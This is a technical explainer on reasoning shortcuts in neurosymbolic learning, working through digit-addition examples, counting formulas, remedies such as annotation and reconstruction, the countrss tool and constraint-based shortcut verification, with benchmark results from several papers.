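Yang and colleagues model Abductive Learning's choice of training targets as a random draw from the combinations that fit the label, with probabilities that depend on the distance function. If the distance is always zero, every combination that fits is equally likely. They prove that the shortcut risk is then lower than under the usual training loss by at least (ln C)/(C − 1) × (C − D − 1), which is 0.57 when the label is the larger of two digits.

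For the zero distance, at least, the result is weaker than the summary in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* suggests, which describes this work as a proof that Abductive Learning reduces shortcut risk by selecting appropriate distance functions. The theorem compares the two training losses for the same extractor, so the concept risk is the same in both cases. Shortcut risk is the concept risk minus the training loss, so it is smaller for Abductive Learning only because the training loss is larger. The theorem doesn't show that training leads to better concepts.

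Random targets can still help a shared extractor. In the task of predicting the larger of two digits, an image of a 0 paired with another 0 always gets the target 0. Paired with a 7, it gets the target 7 in eight cases out of 15 and each smaller digit in one case out of 15. Averaged over all partners, it gets the target 0 in 21% of cases, 1 in 15% and 2 in 12%. The correct digit is the most frequent target, as it is for images of the other nine digits. A shared extractor that learns these frequencies would therefore rank the correct digit first.

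Yang and colleagues get a stronger result for a good distance function. If the selection never gives a wrong combination a probability above κ, and the smoothing restriction holds, then the expected shortcut risk is at most η²(C − D − 1)κ. This bound goes to zero as κ does, but a small κ requires a distance function that can already distinguish the right combination from the wrong ones.

They tested several distance functions on digit addition, using six training sets of 30,000 examples each. They varied the shares of easy and hard sums so that the average number of combinations fitting a label rose from 7.40 at level I to 8.80 at level VI. All six sets were more ambiguous than ordinary addition, where the average is 6.70. One function, Hamming distance, counts the digits that differ from the current prediction. Two others favour combinations with a high probability under either the current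 extractor or a fixed, pretrained network, which classified only 38.24% of MNIST test images correctly. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of single-digit accuracy, in percent, over five runs.

| Method | Level I | Level III | Level VI | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 33.81 ± 25.30 | 21.56 ± 23.61 | 8.85 ± 3.57 | 27.26 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 39.09 ± 16.70 | 18.97 ± 18.07 | 7.24 ± 8.34 | 21.33 |
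| DeepProbLog | 22.85 ± 24.90 | 53.22 ± 0.25 | 2.75 ± 1.01 | 31.72 |
| Abductive Learning, zero distance | 82.24 ± 32.02 | 62.80 ± 43.25 | 31.62 ± 34.03 | 54.04 |
| Abductive Learning, Hamming distance | 80.64 ± 35.41 | 62.84 ± 43.29 | 19.48 ± 14.13 | 51.79 |
| Abductive Learning, current extractor | 89.61 ± 13.27 | 82.05 ± 12.69 | 4.04 ± 7.71 | 57.97 |
| Abductive Learning, pretrained network | 98.63 ± 0.08 | 98.55 ± 0.10 | 98.57 ± 0.13 | 98.57 |

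The pretrained network made the largest difference. Even a poor classifier was good enough to choose among the combinations that fit the label, and digit accuracy stayed above 98% at every level. But this method had outside information about the digits, which the three models at the top of the table lacked. Relying on the current extractor worked well at level I but failed at level VI. Yang and colleagues explain that early mistakes at level VI were more likely to produce wrong targets, which then reinforced those mistakes. Standard deviations of up to 43 points make the other differences between versions of Abductive Learning hard to interpret.

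DeepProbLog at level III shows the gap between label and concept accuracy most clearly, with 93.87% of sums correct but only 53.22% of digits. A shared extractor that assigns one digit to each image couldn't produce this gap on independent pairs. If it misclassified 47% of the digits, exactly one digit would be wrong in about half of the pairs, and each of those sums would be wrong. The model may have classified images differently depending on their position in the pair, or spread its probability over several digits.

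Yang and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a set of frames from driving videos with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Concept accuracy rose from 57.74% with DeepProbLog to 76.96% for Abductive Learning with zero distance and 85.13% with a pretrained network. Action accuracy was 69.00%, 75.17% and 74.03%, respectively. However, most concepts are absent from most frames. Based on the paper's concept counts, a model that declared every concept absent would be right at least 83% of the time, assuming that the test frames are similar.

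### One solution or several

In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) assume an extractor that assigns two images the same concept exactly when they show the same digit, but the digit each concept stands for is not yet fixed. Training then only has to match the ten concepts with the ten digits, which can be done in 10! (3,628,800) ways.

Every training example restricts the match. If a 4 and a 5 have the label 9, the names of their two groups must add up to 9. Together, these restrictions form a constraint satisfaction problem, which a standard solver can handle. He and Li prove that a task is learnable exactly when this problem has one solution. If there are several, all fit the labels equally well, so training isn't guaranteed to find the right one.

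For learnable tasks, He and Li give a sample size of (1/κ) ln(B/ε), where B is the number of combinations and κ is now the probability of the rarest one. A training set of that size probably contains every combination. For the larger of two digits and an error of 10%, the formula gives about 690 pairs, while the factor c^(2M − 2)/ε^M in the 2023 theorem is alone 10,000. The difference is largely because He and Li's extractor doesn't have to learn what the digits look like.

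They object to M-unambiguity because M copies of the same concept aren't always a valid input for the rules. Their own condition doesn't need such inputs, and subtraction satisfies it if all pairs occur. When all combinations are valid and occur in training, every M-unambiguous rule also has a single solution. If pairs are missing, an M-unambiguous rule can have more than one solution, as the 120 permutations of the small digits show.

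When there are several solutions, He and Li bound the average error by d/L, where d is the number of concepts on which the solutions disagree and L is the total number of concepts. In modular addition, the label is the remainder after dividing the sum by k. For k = 9, the only wrong solution swaps 0 and 9, so d/L is 0.2. For k = 10, there is also only one wrong solution, but it shifts every digit by 5, so d/L is 1. The number of solutions is therefore a poor guide to the possible error. The bound assumes that all concepts are equally common. If zeros and nines made up half of the images, swapping them would cause an error of 50%, not 20%.

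He and Li tested this with networks pretrained to group similar images. On addition and multiplication, which have a single solution, reducing the label error also reduced the concept error for numbers of up to four digits. On modular addition with high disagreement, concept accuracy stayed low even as the training set grew.

Combining tasks can leave a single solution. With k = 3 or k = 4 alone, the solutions disagree on all ten digits, but only the correct solution satisfies both tasks. Combining k = 2 and k = 3 reduces the disagreement only to eight digits. Direct calculation shows that the labels fix 4 and 5, but the extractor can still swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9.

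### Why the results are consistent

An unrestricted extractor can read the pair (0, 7) as (3, 7) and still read (0, 0) correctly, so both labels are right. A shared extractor that reads a 0 as a 3 next to a 7 also does so next to another 0, and it gets the label of that second pair wrong. The proof of the 2023 bound relies on such repeated errors, while the proof by Yang and colleagues relies on avoiding them. Marconato and colleagues account for the extractor's restrictions by including only the remappings it can produce in their count of deterministic shortcuts.

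With a finite training set, however, sharing one network isn't enough. If 3,000 pairs are drawn from the 60,000 MNIST training images, most of the images used appear in only one pair. A network that can memorize individual images could read a particular 0 as a 3 because its only partner was a 7, and still fit every training label. He and Li prove that this problem exists whenever a label fits more than one combination and the extractor is flexible enough. They recommend pretraining, so that images of the same digit are already close together in the network's internal representation.

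The 2023 theorem uses the Natarajan dimension to account for memorization. If the training set is large enough relative to this dimension, a classifier that fits all training labels also predicts most new labels correctly, and M-unambiguity then limits its errors on the digits. Yang and colleagues allow the extractor to be any function. The set of all functions has no finite Natarajan dimension when there are infinitely many possible images, so the theorem can't tell us how many training examples would be enough in their setting.

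## Adding two digits: how many shortcuts there are and what removes them

The earlier training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, is small enough to list every shortcut and see which ones each remedy removes. Marconato and colleagues use it in their overview, with a shared extractor. As with the larger of two digits, such an extractor has no shortcuts if all 100 pairs occur in training, so the trouble here comes from the missing pairs. (Counts without a named source are direct calculations.)

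### Sixty remappings for two sums

Let α(4) be the digit that the extractor returns for an image of a 4, and so on for the other digits. The first sum is right if α(4) and α(5) add up to 9, which leaves ten choices, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). The second is right if α(3) and α(2) add up to 5, which leaves six choices, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). The two sums have no digit in common, so 10 × 6 = 60 remappings get both sums right. One reads every digit correctly, and the other 59 are shortcuts. Of these, 45 misread all four digits and 14 misread two.

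Marconato and colleagues then add two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the extractor to read 5 correctly, which fixes 4 through the sum 9 and 3 through the sum 8. The 3 then fixes 2 through the sum 5. Only the correct remapping remains, while either example alone would leave six remappings.

More examples don't always help this much. Adding 4 + 3 = 7 and 5 + 2 = 7 instead also leaves six remappings, because each of the four sums combines a 4 or a 2 with a 5 or a 3. The extractor can read 4 and 2 one higher and 5 and 3 one lower without changing any sum, and it can shift them further until a digit would leave the range from 0 to 9. The example 5 + 5 prevents this, because both 5s would shift in the same direction and change the sum.

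### The counting formula

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues published a formula for this count that works for other tasks too. Let g be a true combination of concepts, β the rule that maps a combination to its label, and A the set of deterministic remappings that the extractor can learn. Then

number of remappings = Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support }, summed over every α in A.

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the remappings that produce the correct label for every combination in the training data. This count always includes the correct remapping, so the number of deterministic shortcuts is the count minus one.

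Counting remappings of digits instead of images requires assuming that an image determines its digits and that the digits determine the label. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, each deterministic remapping corresponds to exactly one extractor that treats all images of the same digit combination alike. An extractor that reads a pair correctly or incorrectly depending on the handwriting counts as a mixture of remappings.

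Each part of the formula corresponds to one of four causes of shortcuts. The rules determine which combinations share a label. If the labels were the two-digit numbers 45 and 32 instead of the sums, only one of the 60 remappings would pass. The support determines how many combinations a remapping has to get right, which is why 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 help. The training objective determines the condition in the braces. Training on labels alone requires only correct labels, but an additional loss term can impose further conditions. The architecture of the extractor determines the set A.

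The number of remappings depends heavily on the extractor's architecture. A joint extractor also has 60 for the original two sums, since each pair has the same choices as before. But the two additional examples no longer reduce the count, because a joint extractor can read the 5 in (5, 5) differently from the 5 in (4, 5). It has nine choices for each new pair, so the count rises to 60 × 9 × 9 = 4,860.

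With all 100 pairs, a joint extractor can send each pair to any pair with the same sum. A sum s fits s + 1 pairs up to 9 and 19 − s pairs above that. Marconato and colleagues' formula then gives

(1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸

remappings. The larger of two digits has even more. For shared extractors there is no such compact formula, and in larger tasks a program has to do the counting.

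### Why zero deterministic shortcuts is enough

The formula doesn't count extractors that spread their probability over several combinations. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, every optimal extractor of this kind is a mixture of deterministic optimal ones. Two deterministic optima can therefore produce infinitely many others, although models that treat the concepts as independent can't represent all of these mixtures.

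A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, restated in an overview by Marconato and colleagues, extends this to other inference layers. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, it has no shortcuts at all, and every model with the highest possible likelihood has learned the correct concepts. The theorem keeps the two assumptions of the counting formula and adds a condition on the inference layer, called extremality. When the layer is given a mixture of two combinations with different labels, its highest label probability must be lower than the highest it gives to either combination alone.

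DeepProbLog meets this condition. For example, if the extractor gives 70% probability to (4, 5), whose sum is 9, and 30% to (4, 4), whose sum is 8, the most probable label gets only 70%. If the extractor were certain of either pair, that pair's label would get 100%.

If an inference layer considered only the most probable combination, it would return 9 with full certainty, and training would not penalize the 30% on (4, 4). An extractor could then be optimal without being correct, even in a task with no deterministic shortcuts. Extremality excludes this, so an optimal extractor gives probability only to combinations that fit the label. Picking one of these for each input produces a deterministic remapping that also gets every label right. If only one such remapping exists, the extractor must put all its probability on it.

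According to the overview, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators also satisfy extremality. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect likelihood, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the outcome it describes. It also excludes rules that allow several labels for one combination. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that such rules can have non-deterministic shortcuts that aren't mixtures of deterministic optima.

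### Annotating some of the digits

The most direct remedy is to annotate some concepts and penalize the extractor for misclassifying them. In the example with two sums, annotating the 4s also fixes the 5s, because they must add up to 9, and leaves six remappings. Annotating the 3s as well leaves only the correct one. The choice of digits matters. Annotating the 4s and the 5s would still leave six remappings, because neither annotation constrains the second sum.

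A joint extractor needs far more annotation, because learning to read a 4 in one pair doesn't determine how it reads a 4 in another. Marconato and colleagues worked out in 2023 that if a label fits n combinations and k of them are annotated, n^(n − k) choices remain for that label. Removing every shortcut in full digit addition therefore requires annotating 98 of the 100 pairs, all except (0, 0) and (9, 9), whose sums no other pair shares.

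The number of annotated combinations is proportional to the number of possible combinations, so it grows exponentially with the number of digits. A shared extractor can reduce the annotation work, as can prototypes, which anchor each concept to a few labelled examples.

### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

Reconstruction needs no annotations. It adds a decoder network that rebuilds the images from the concepts. Because a digit's value doesn't determine how it looks, the extractor also outputs variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. As long as these variables carry no information about the digits, the decoder can't reliably reconstruct both of two digit combinations that the extractor maps to the same concepts. The reconstruction loss therefore permits only remappings that assign different concepts to different combinations.

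For the two sums, this condition removes none of the 60 remappings. The pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2) have different sums, so a remapping that gets the labels right never sends them to the same pair. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues argue that reconstruction excludes a remapping that maps 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4, because the value 4 then stands for both a 2 and a 5.

That is true only if the decoder draws each digit from that digit's concept alone. A decoder that receives both concepts gets (5, 4) for the first pair and (1, 4) for the second, so it can distinguish them. Decoding each digit separately would leave the 36 remappings that keep all four digits distinct.

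Reconstruction removes a larger share of the shortcuts when many pairs have the same sum. With reconstruction, a joint extractor on full digit addition can only rearrange the pairs within each sum, which reduces the number of possible remappings from 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹. Reconstruction also lowers the number of pairs that need annotations from 98 to 81, because the last pair for each sum follows from the others.

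Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction on the parity of three bits, where it reduces the number of remappings from 65,536 to 576. Their model rebuilt the input correctly but still learned a shortcut.

Contrastive learning also separates different inputs, but without a decoder. It trains a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. In the example with two sums, it could at best keep the four digits distinct. That would again leave 36 remappings, because contrastive learning doesn't connect any image to a particular number. The overview lists it as a possible remedy but gives no guarantee that it reduces the number of shortcuts and, as of August 2026, lists no evaluation of it on digit addition.

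### Spreading predictions over all digits

Entropy maximization discourages collapse, in which the extractor uses only a few of the available concept values. Manhaeve and colleagues used it in 2021 to improve the concepts that DeepProbLog learns. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested a version that averages the predictions for each position in the pair and rewards an even spread over the ten digits.

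In the example with two sums, the left digit is a 4 or a 3 and the right digit is a 5 or a 2. If both sums are equally common, the correct remapping has an entropy of 0.30, on a scale where an even spread over all ten digits gives 1. But 47 of the 59 shortcuts have the same entropy, so the method can't distinguish them from the correct remapping.

A joint extractor can even raise its entropy by misreading the digits. It can assign different images of the pair (4, 5) to all ten pairs that add up to 9, and do the same with (3, 2) and the six pairs that add up to 5. This raises the entropy to 0.96 while keeping every sum correct. Marconato and colleagues warn of this conflict in tasks where only a few of the possible concepts occur. They add in their overview that no formal result shows that entropy maximization reduces the number of shortcuts.

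### Reading each digit separately

Processing each digit separately, which the literature calls disentanglement, is the only one of these remedies that works by restricting the set of remappings A. Marconato and colleagues tested it on full digit addition, with 42,000 training examples covering all 100 pairs of digits. For each method, they trained models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of the 30 had learned a shortcut.

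With a joint extractor, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the models with Semantic Loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks. With one shared network for both digits, none of the models learned a shortcut. (A figure of 82.9% doesn't correspond to a whole number of models out of 30, so the total for Semantic Loss was presumably different.)

This case favors separate processing the most, because the pairs with two equal digits determine the value of every digit. With only the original two sums, a shared extractor has as many remappings as a joint one. Separate processing also helps less if each position has its own network. For the four sums 4 + 5, 3 + 2, 5 + 5 and 5 + 3, two independent networks still have 48 remappings, because they can classify the same digit differently on the left and on the right.

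### Adding a second task

We can't make the rule of addition stricter without turning it into a different rule, but we can add a second task that uses the same digits. A remapping then has to produce the correct label for both tasks. Marconato and colleagues proved that training on both tasks is equivalent to training on a single task that combines their rules.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues first add a question to the task, whether the left digit is larger than the right one. The answer is no for (4, 5) and yes for (3, 2). These answers leave 5 × 3 = 15 of the 60 remappings. One of the remaining shortcuts reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

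They then add the product instead, with the labels 20 and 6, and wrongly claim that only the correct remapping gets both the sums and the products right. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither 4 + 5 nor 4 × 5, and the same goes for 2 and 3, so four remappings remain and three of them are shortcuts.

The sum and product together determine which two digits occur, but not their order. A third task, identifying the larger digit, determines the order, so all three tasks together leave only the correct remapping. Given all 100 pairs, a joint extractor would have 2⁹⁰ remappings (about 1.2 × 10²⁷) with only the sum and product, but just the correct one with all three tasks.

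Training on the product as well as the sum can remove every shortcut when the training pairs overlap. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with only three pairs, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With sums alone, there is one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. With products alone, the extractor must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any digit. With both, only the correct mapping remains.

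All the models in this experiment had a shared extractor. The table shows mean F1 scores over ten runs, in percent. The F1 score for a digit is high only if the model correctly classifies most images of that digit and seldom mistakes other digits for it.

| Training task | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic Loss: labels | Semantic Loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
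|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Using both tasks worked for all three models. With the product alone, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored above 75% on the digits even though they never recognized a 2.

The number of shortcuts shouldn't be read as the probability that a model learns one. The sum has only one shortcut, and the correct remapping fits the sums just as well, but the models misclassified the digits in practically every run. The product has 19 shortcuts if the extractor can classify 2 as any of the ten digits, yet its concept scores were higher than the sum's.

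### Addition with most pairs missing

Marconato and colleagues also tested remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition in which only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs occur. The even digits appear in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders. The training set has 6,720 examples.

None of these sums combines an even digit with an odd one, and no digit occurs next to itself. A shared extractor can therefore shift the even digits up and down against each other, as in the example with 4 + 3 and 5 + 2, and do the same with the odd digits. Each group has six remappings that stay between 0 and 9, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 in total. (The paper gives 7 × 7 = 49, but its own equations allow only six for each group.)

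Of the 35 shortcuts, 25 misread all ten digits and the other ten misread five of them. One shortcut swaps each even digit with an odd one (0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9). Two others are collapsed. One reads every digit as 2, 4 or 6, and the other reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7.

In theory, annotating the 4s and 9s is enough to remove every shortcut, because one known digit determines all the others in its group. If the decoder receives both concepts, as it did in these experiments, reconstruction leaves four remappings, one of which exchanges even and odd digits. Entropy maximization can't exclude this exchange either if all the sums are equally common, because the exchange uses each digit as often as the correct remapping does.

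The table shows mean test-set F1 scores over ten runs, in percent. "Annotations" means that the 4s and 9s had concept labels.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic Loss: labels | Semantic Loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
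| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Annotations | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and annotations | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks misclassified nearly all the digits while still getting nearly all the sums right. Random guessing would give a concept score of about 10%, so scores below 1% indicate that the models misread the digits systematically. In the runs with the best label scores, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks predicted only three different digits.

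In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues proposed a measure of collapse, defined as one minus the share of concept values that the extractor uses. An extractor that uses three of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.7. An extractor that swaps even and odd digits still uses all ten, so its collapse is zero and the measure can't detect the swap.

No single remedy solved the problem for any of the models, not even the annotations that are sufficient in theory. With annotations alone, DeepProbLog's best run misclassified even the annotated 4s and 9s. For Logic Tensor Networks, the annotations interfered with the original training objective and ended up with a weight of only 0.01. Settings were chosen mainly by label scores on validation data, as is common in the field, and these scores don't measure whether the concepts are correct.

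The model with Semantic Loss learned the annotated digits but misread others. Any remapping that reads 4 and 9 correctly and satisfies all the sums must also read the other digits correctly, so this model's concepts must have violated the rule of addition. It could still predict the right sums because it uses a separate network to predict them. Marconato and colleagues suspect that this extra flexibility is why the remedies helped Semantic Loss less than the other two models.

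Combining annotations with entropy maximization raised the concept score to 88.0% for DeepProbLog and 98.6% for Logic Tensor Networks, probably because entropy maximization discourages collapse and the annotations rule out swapping even and odd digits. Adding reconstruction brought DeepProbLog to 96.2%, just above the rough threshold of 95% below which Marconato and colleagues suspect a shortcut. Semantic Loss never got above 61.5%.

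These experiments date from 2023. In 2024, the remedy that worked best for Yang and colleagues was a weak pretrained classifier, which, like the annotated 4s and 9s, relied on outside information about the digits. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still say that finding effective remedies that need little annotation is an open problem.

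## Checking a set of rules for shortcuts before training

Counting shortcuts by hand works for two sums, but not for rules with 20 concepts. A program can do it from the rules, the intended meaning of each concept and the concept combinations that occur in the training data. It needs no images and no trained network, so a developer can find out before training whether the labels determine the concepts. (As before, counts without a named source are direct calculations.)

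### Counting remappings with countrss

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of test tasks for reasoning shortcuts, and countrss, a program that counts them. A compact formula gives the count for extractors that process the parts of an input jointly, so countrss is for extractors that process them separately.

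The program represents each remapping as a matrix of zeros and ones. Each digit is written as a list of ten entries, with a 1 in that digit's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the matrix by this list gives the list for the predicted digit. Each column therefore records which digit the extractor returns for one true digit.

The matrix entries serve as true-or-false variables in a logical formula. For the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, one variable is true if the extractor reads 4 as 3, and another is true if it reads 5 as 6. The formula requires each digit to have exactly one reading and the readings to add up to the right sums. Its solutions are the 60 remappings found earlier. A model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions without having to list them all, finds this number.

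countrss can count exactly or, for larger tasks, approximately. Approximate counters usually guarantee that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the true number, with a chosen probability. This is good enough for comparing tasks. To find out whether any shortcut exists, we don't need a count at all, because a single solution other than the correct one settles the question. The results rest on the same two assumptions as the counting formula. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, every task in rsbench meets the program's requirements except BDD-OIA, the set of frames from driving videos.

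The demonstration of countrss used two rules for three bits. Under AND, the label is 1 only if all three bits are 1. Under exclusive-or, it is 1 if the number of ones is odd. With all eight combinations in the training data, countrss found 6 remappings for AND and 24 for exclusive-or. Each count includes the correct remapping, leaving 5 and 23 shortcuts. Under AND, the extractor can only reorder the bits, which gives 3! = 6 remappings. Under exclusive-or, it can also invert any two bits or none for each order, which gives 6 × 4 = 24.

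With a single training example, the count for exclusive-or rises to 192. For AND, it rises to 48 if the example's label is 1 and to 336 if it is 0. These numbers imply 384 candidate matrices, from six orders of the three bits and four functions for each bit (keep it, invert it, always return 0 or always return 1). For any example, one eighth of the matrices predict (1, 1, 1), the only combination with the label 1 under AND.

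The table compares different extractors by the number of remappings that get all eight labels right, including the correct one.

| Extractor | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network, bits kept in order | 1 | 1 |
| A separate network for each position | 1 | 4 |
| Bits processed separately, in any order (countrss) | 6 | 24 |
| Joint extractor | 823,543 | 65,536 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the counts of 6 and 24 that exclusive-or is more ambiguous than AND. For a joint extractor, AND is more ambiguous, because it gives the label 0 to seven of the eight combinations. A count therefore applies only to the kind of extractor it was computed for.

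### Shortcuts as extra solutions

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, as He and Li did when they asked which tasks are learnable. In its digit tasks, the unknowns are the values the extractor returns for each true digit, and the training labels constrain them. Every solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

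The paper's main example has four digits, 0 to 3, and two conditions. The readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. The analysis allows only one-to-one remappings, which use each value exactly once. The extractor can read 0 as any of the four values, and the first condition then determines how it reads 3. The two remaining values go to 1 and 2 in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 solutions. One is the correct reading and the other seven are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps 1 and 2, and another reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 3 and 2.

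Requiring the extractor to read 1 correctly reduces the eight solutions to two, not to four as both the preprint and the published conference version state. An extractor that reads 1 correctly must also read 2 correctly, so it can only keep 0 and 3 or swap them. Four solutions would remain if different digits could share a value, but then there would have been sixteen at the start. A worked example in the preprint's appendix also gives two.

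Takemura and colleagues also ask how many digits someone would have to annotate to single out the correct solution. With r possible values and k shortcuts, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) annotations, rounded up, because each annotation can distinguish at most r cases. Annotating every digit on which the solutions disagree is always enough. In the example, these limits are 2 and 4. Two annotations are enough if they come from different pairs, such as 0 and 1. If someone annotated 0 and 3, one annotation would be redundant because the first condition already links them.

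### Why testing swaps isn't enough

A quick test is to take a solution, exchange two concept values and check whether the result still satisfies all the conditions. Takemura and colleagues say that the rules have the discrimination property if no such exchange ever turns one solution into another. Any task without one-to-one shortcuts has this property, because the intended remapping is the only solution, and exchanging two values in that remapping gives a different one, which must violate some condition.

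Rules can have the discrimination property and still allow shortcuts. Suppose there are three digits, 0, 1 and 2, and counting wraps around, so that 0 follows 2. The rules require the reading of 1 to be one more than the reading of 0, and the reading of 2 to be one more than the reading of 1. The correct remapping (0, 1, 2) satisfies both conditions, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which are shortcuts. The rules still have the discrimination property, because exchanging any two values breaks at least one condition.

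A test that swaps one pair of digits at a time would also miss the only shortcut in modular addition with k = 10. This shortcut shifts every digit by 5, which swaps five pairs at once.

The three-digit example has shortcuts even though its conditions connect all three digits, unlike the four-digit example, where the conditions fall into two unrelated pairs. Checking that the conditions don't split into unrelated groups is therefore not enough to rule out shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues leave open which properties of the rules would guarantee a single solution.

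### What the one-to-one assumption hides

MNIST-Half is a version of digit addition with the digits from 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the extractor to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads 2 as x, it must read 3 as 5 − x and 4 as 6 − x. All three values have to lie between 0 and 4, so x can be 2, 3 or 4:

| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | One-to-one? |
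|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes, and correct |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No, 2 and 4 share a value |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | No, 1 and 3 share a value |

MNIST-Half has no shortcuts if we consider only one-to-one remappings, but it has two if digits can share a value. An extractor with ten output classes would have five, since x could then be any integer from 0 to 5.

The verification algorithm of Takemura and colleagues considers only one-to-one remappings, so it wrongly declares MNIST-Half free of shortcuts. The intended remapping is the task's only one-to-one solution, but the task has other solutions that aren't one-to-one. Takemura and colleagues argue that the restriction loses no generality when checking whether a task is free of shortcuts, which would be true if the intended remapping were the only solution of any kind. In their experiments, they report the number of solutions both with and without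 the restriction.

Ordinary training doesn't force an extractor to use every value, so the extractor can collapse several digits into one value. MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, has 35 shortcuts, and only one of them, the exchange of even and odd digits, is one-to-one. A check limited to one-to-one shortcuts would therefore miss the collapsed shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues found in trained models.

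### Finding and repairing shortcuts

The verification algorithm uses answer set programming, in which a program lists the available choices and the conditions they must meet, and a solver returns all valid combinations. It first checks that the intended remapping satisfies the rules. It then excludes this remapping and searches for others. If it finds none, the rules allow no shortcuts of the kind it searched for.

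If the search finds a shortcut, the repair algorithm picks a concept that the shortcut gets wrong and requires the extractor to read it correctly. It repeats this until no shortcut remains. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so Takemura and colleagues conclude that k shortcuts require at most k rounds. In the four-digit example, requiring the extractor to read 1 correctly leaves a single shortcut, and adding the same requirement for 0 removes it.

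A better bound on the number of rounds is the number of concepts, because any remaining shortcut must agree with the conditions added so far, so each round fixes a new concept. Enforcing a condition such as "images of a 1 must be read as 1" requires images that someone has annotated as a 1, so the added conditions aren't ordinary rules, and the algorithm is a way of choosing which concepts to annotate.

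Takemura and colleagues prove that these problems are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed shortcut, but no known method always gives a short proof that none exists. The proof translates any logical formula into a set of rules. Each variable gets two neural outputs and two concept values, "true" and "false", and a remapping can match them in either order. The rules accept a remapping other than the intended one only if its truth values satisfy the formula, so a shortcut exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

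The translation produces one shortcut for each solution of the formula, so counting shortcuts is as hard as counting solutions, and the problem is #P-complete. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard if the algorithm must choose from a list of candidate conditions that can each fix several concepts. In that case the problem includes set cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list.

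### Eight benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench. The number of concepts in the table is the number of unknowns in their encoding. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, so the largest solution counts are lower limits. The last column shows how many conditions the repair algorithm added when concepts could share values.

| Task | Concepts | Shortcuts, shared values allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one | Conditions added |
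|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
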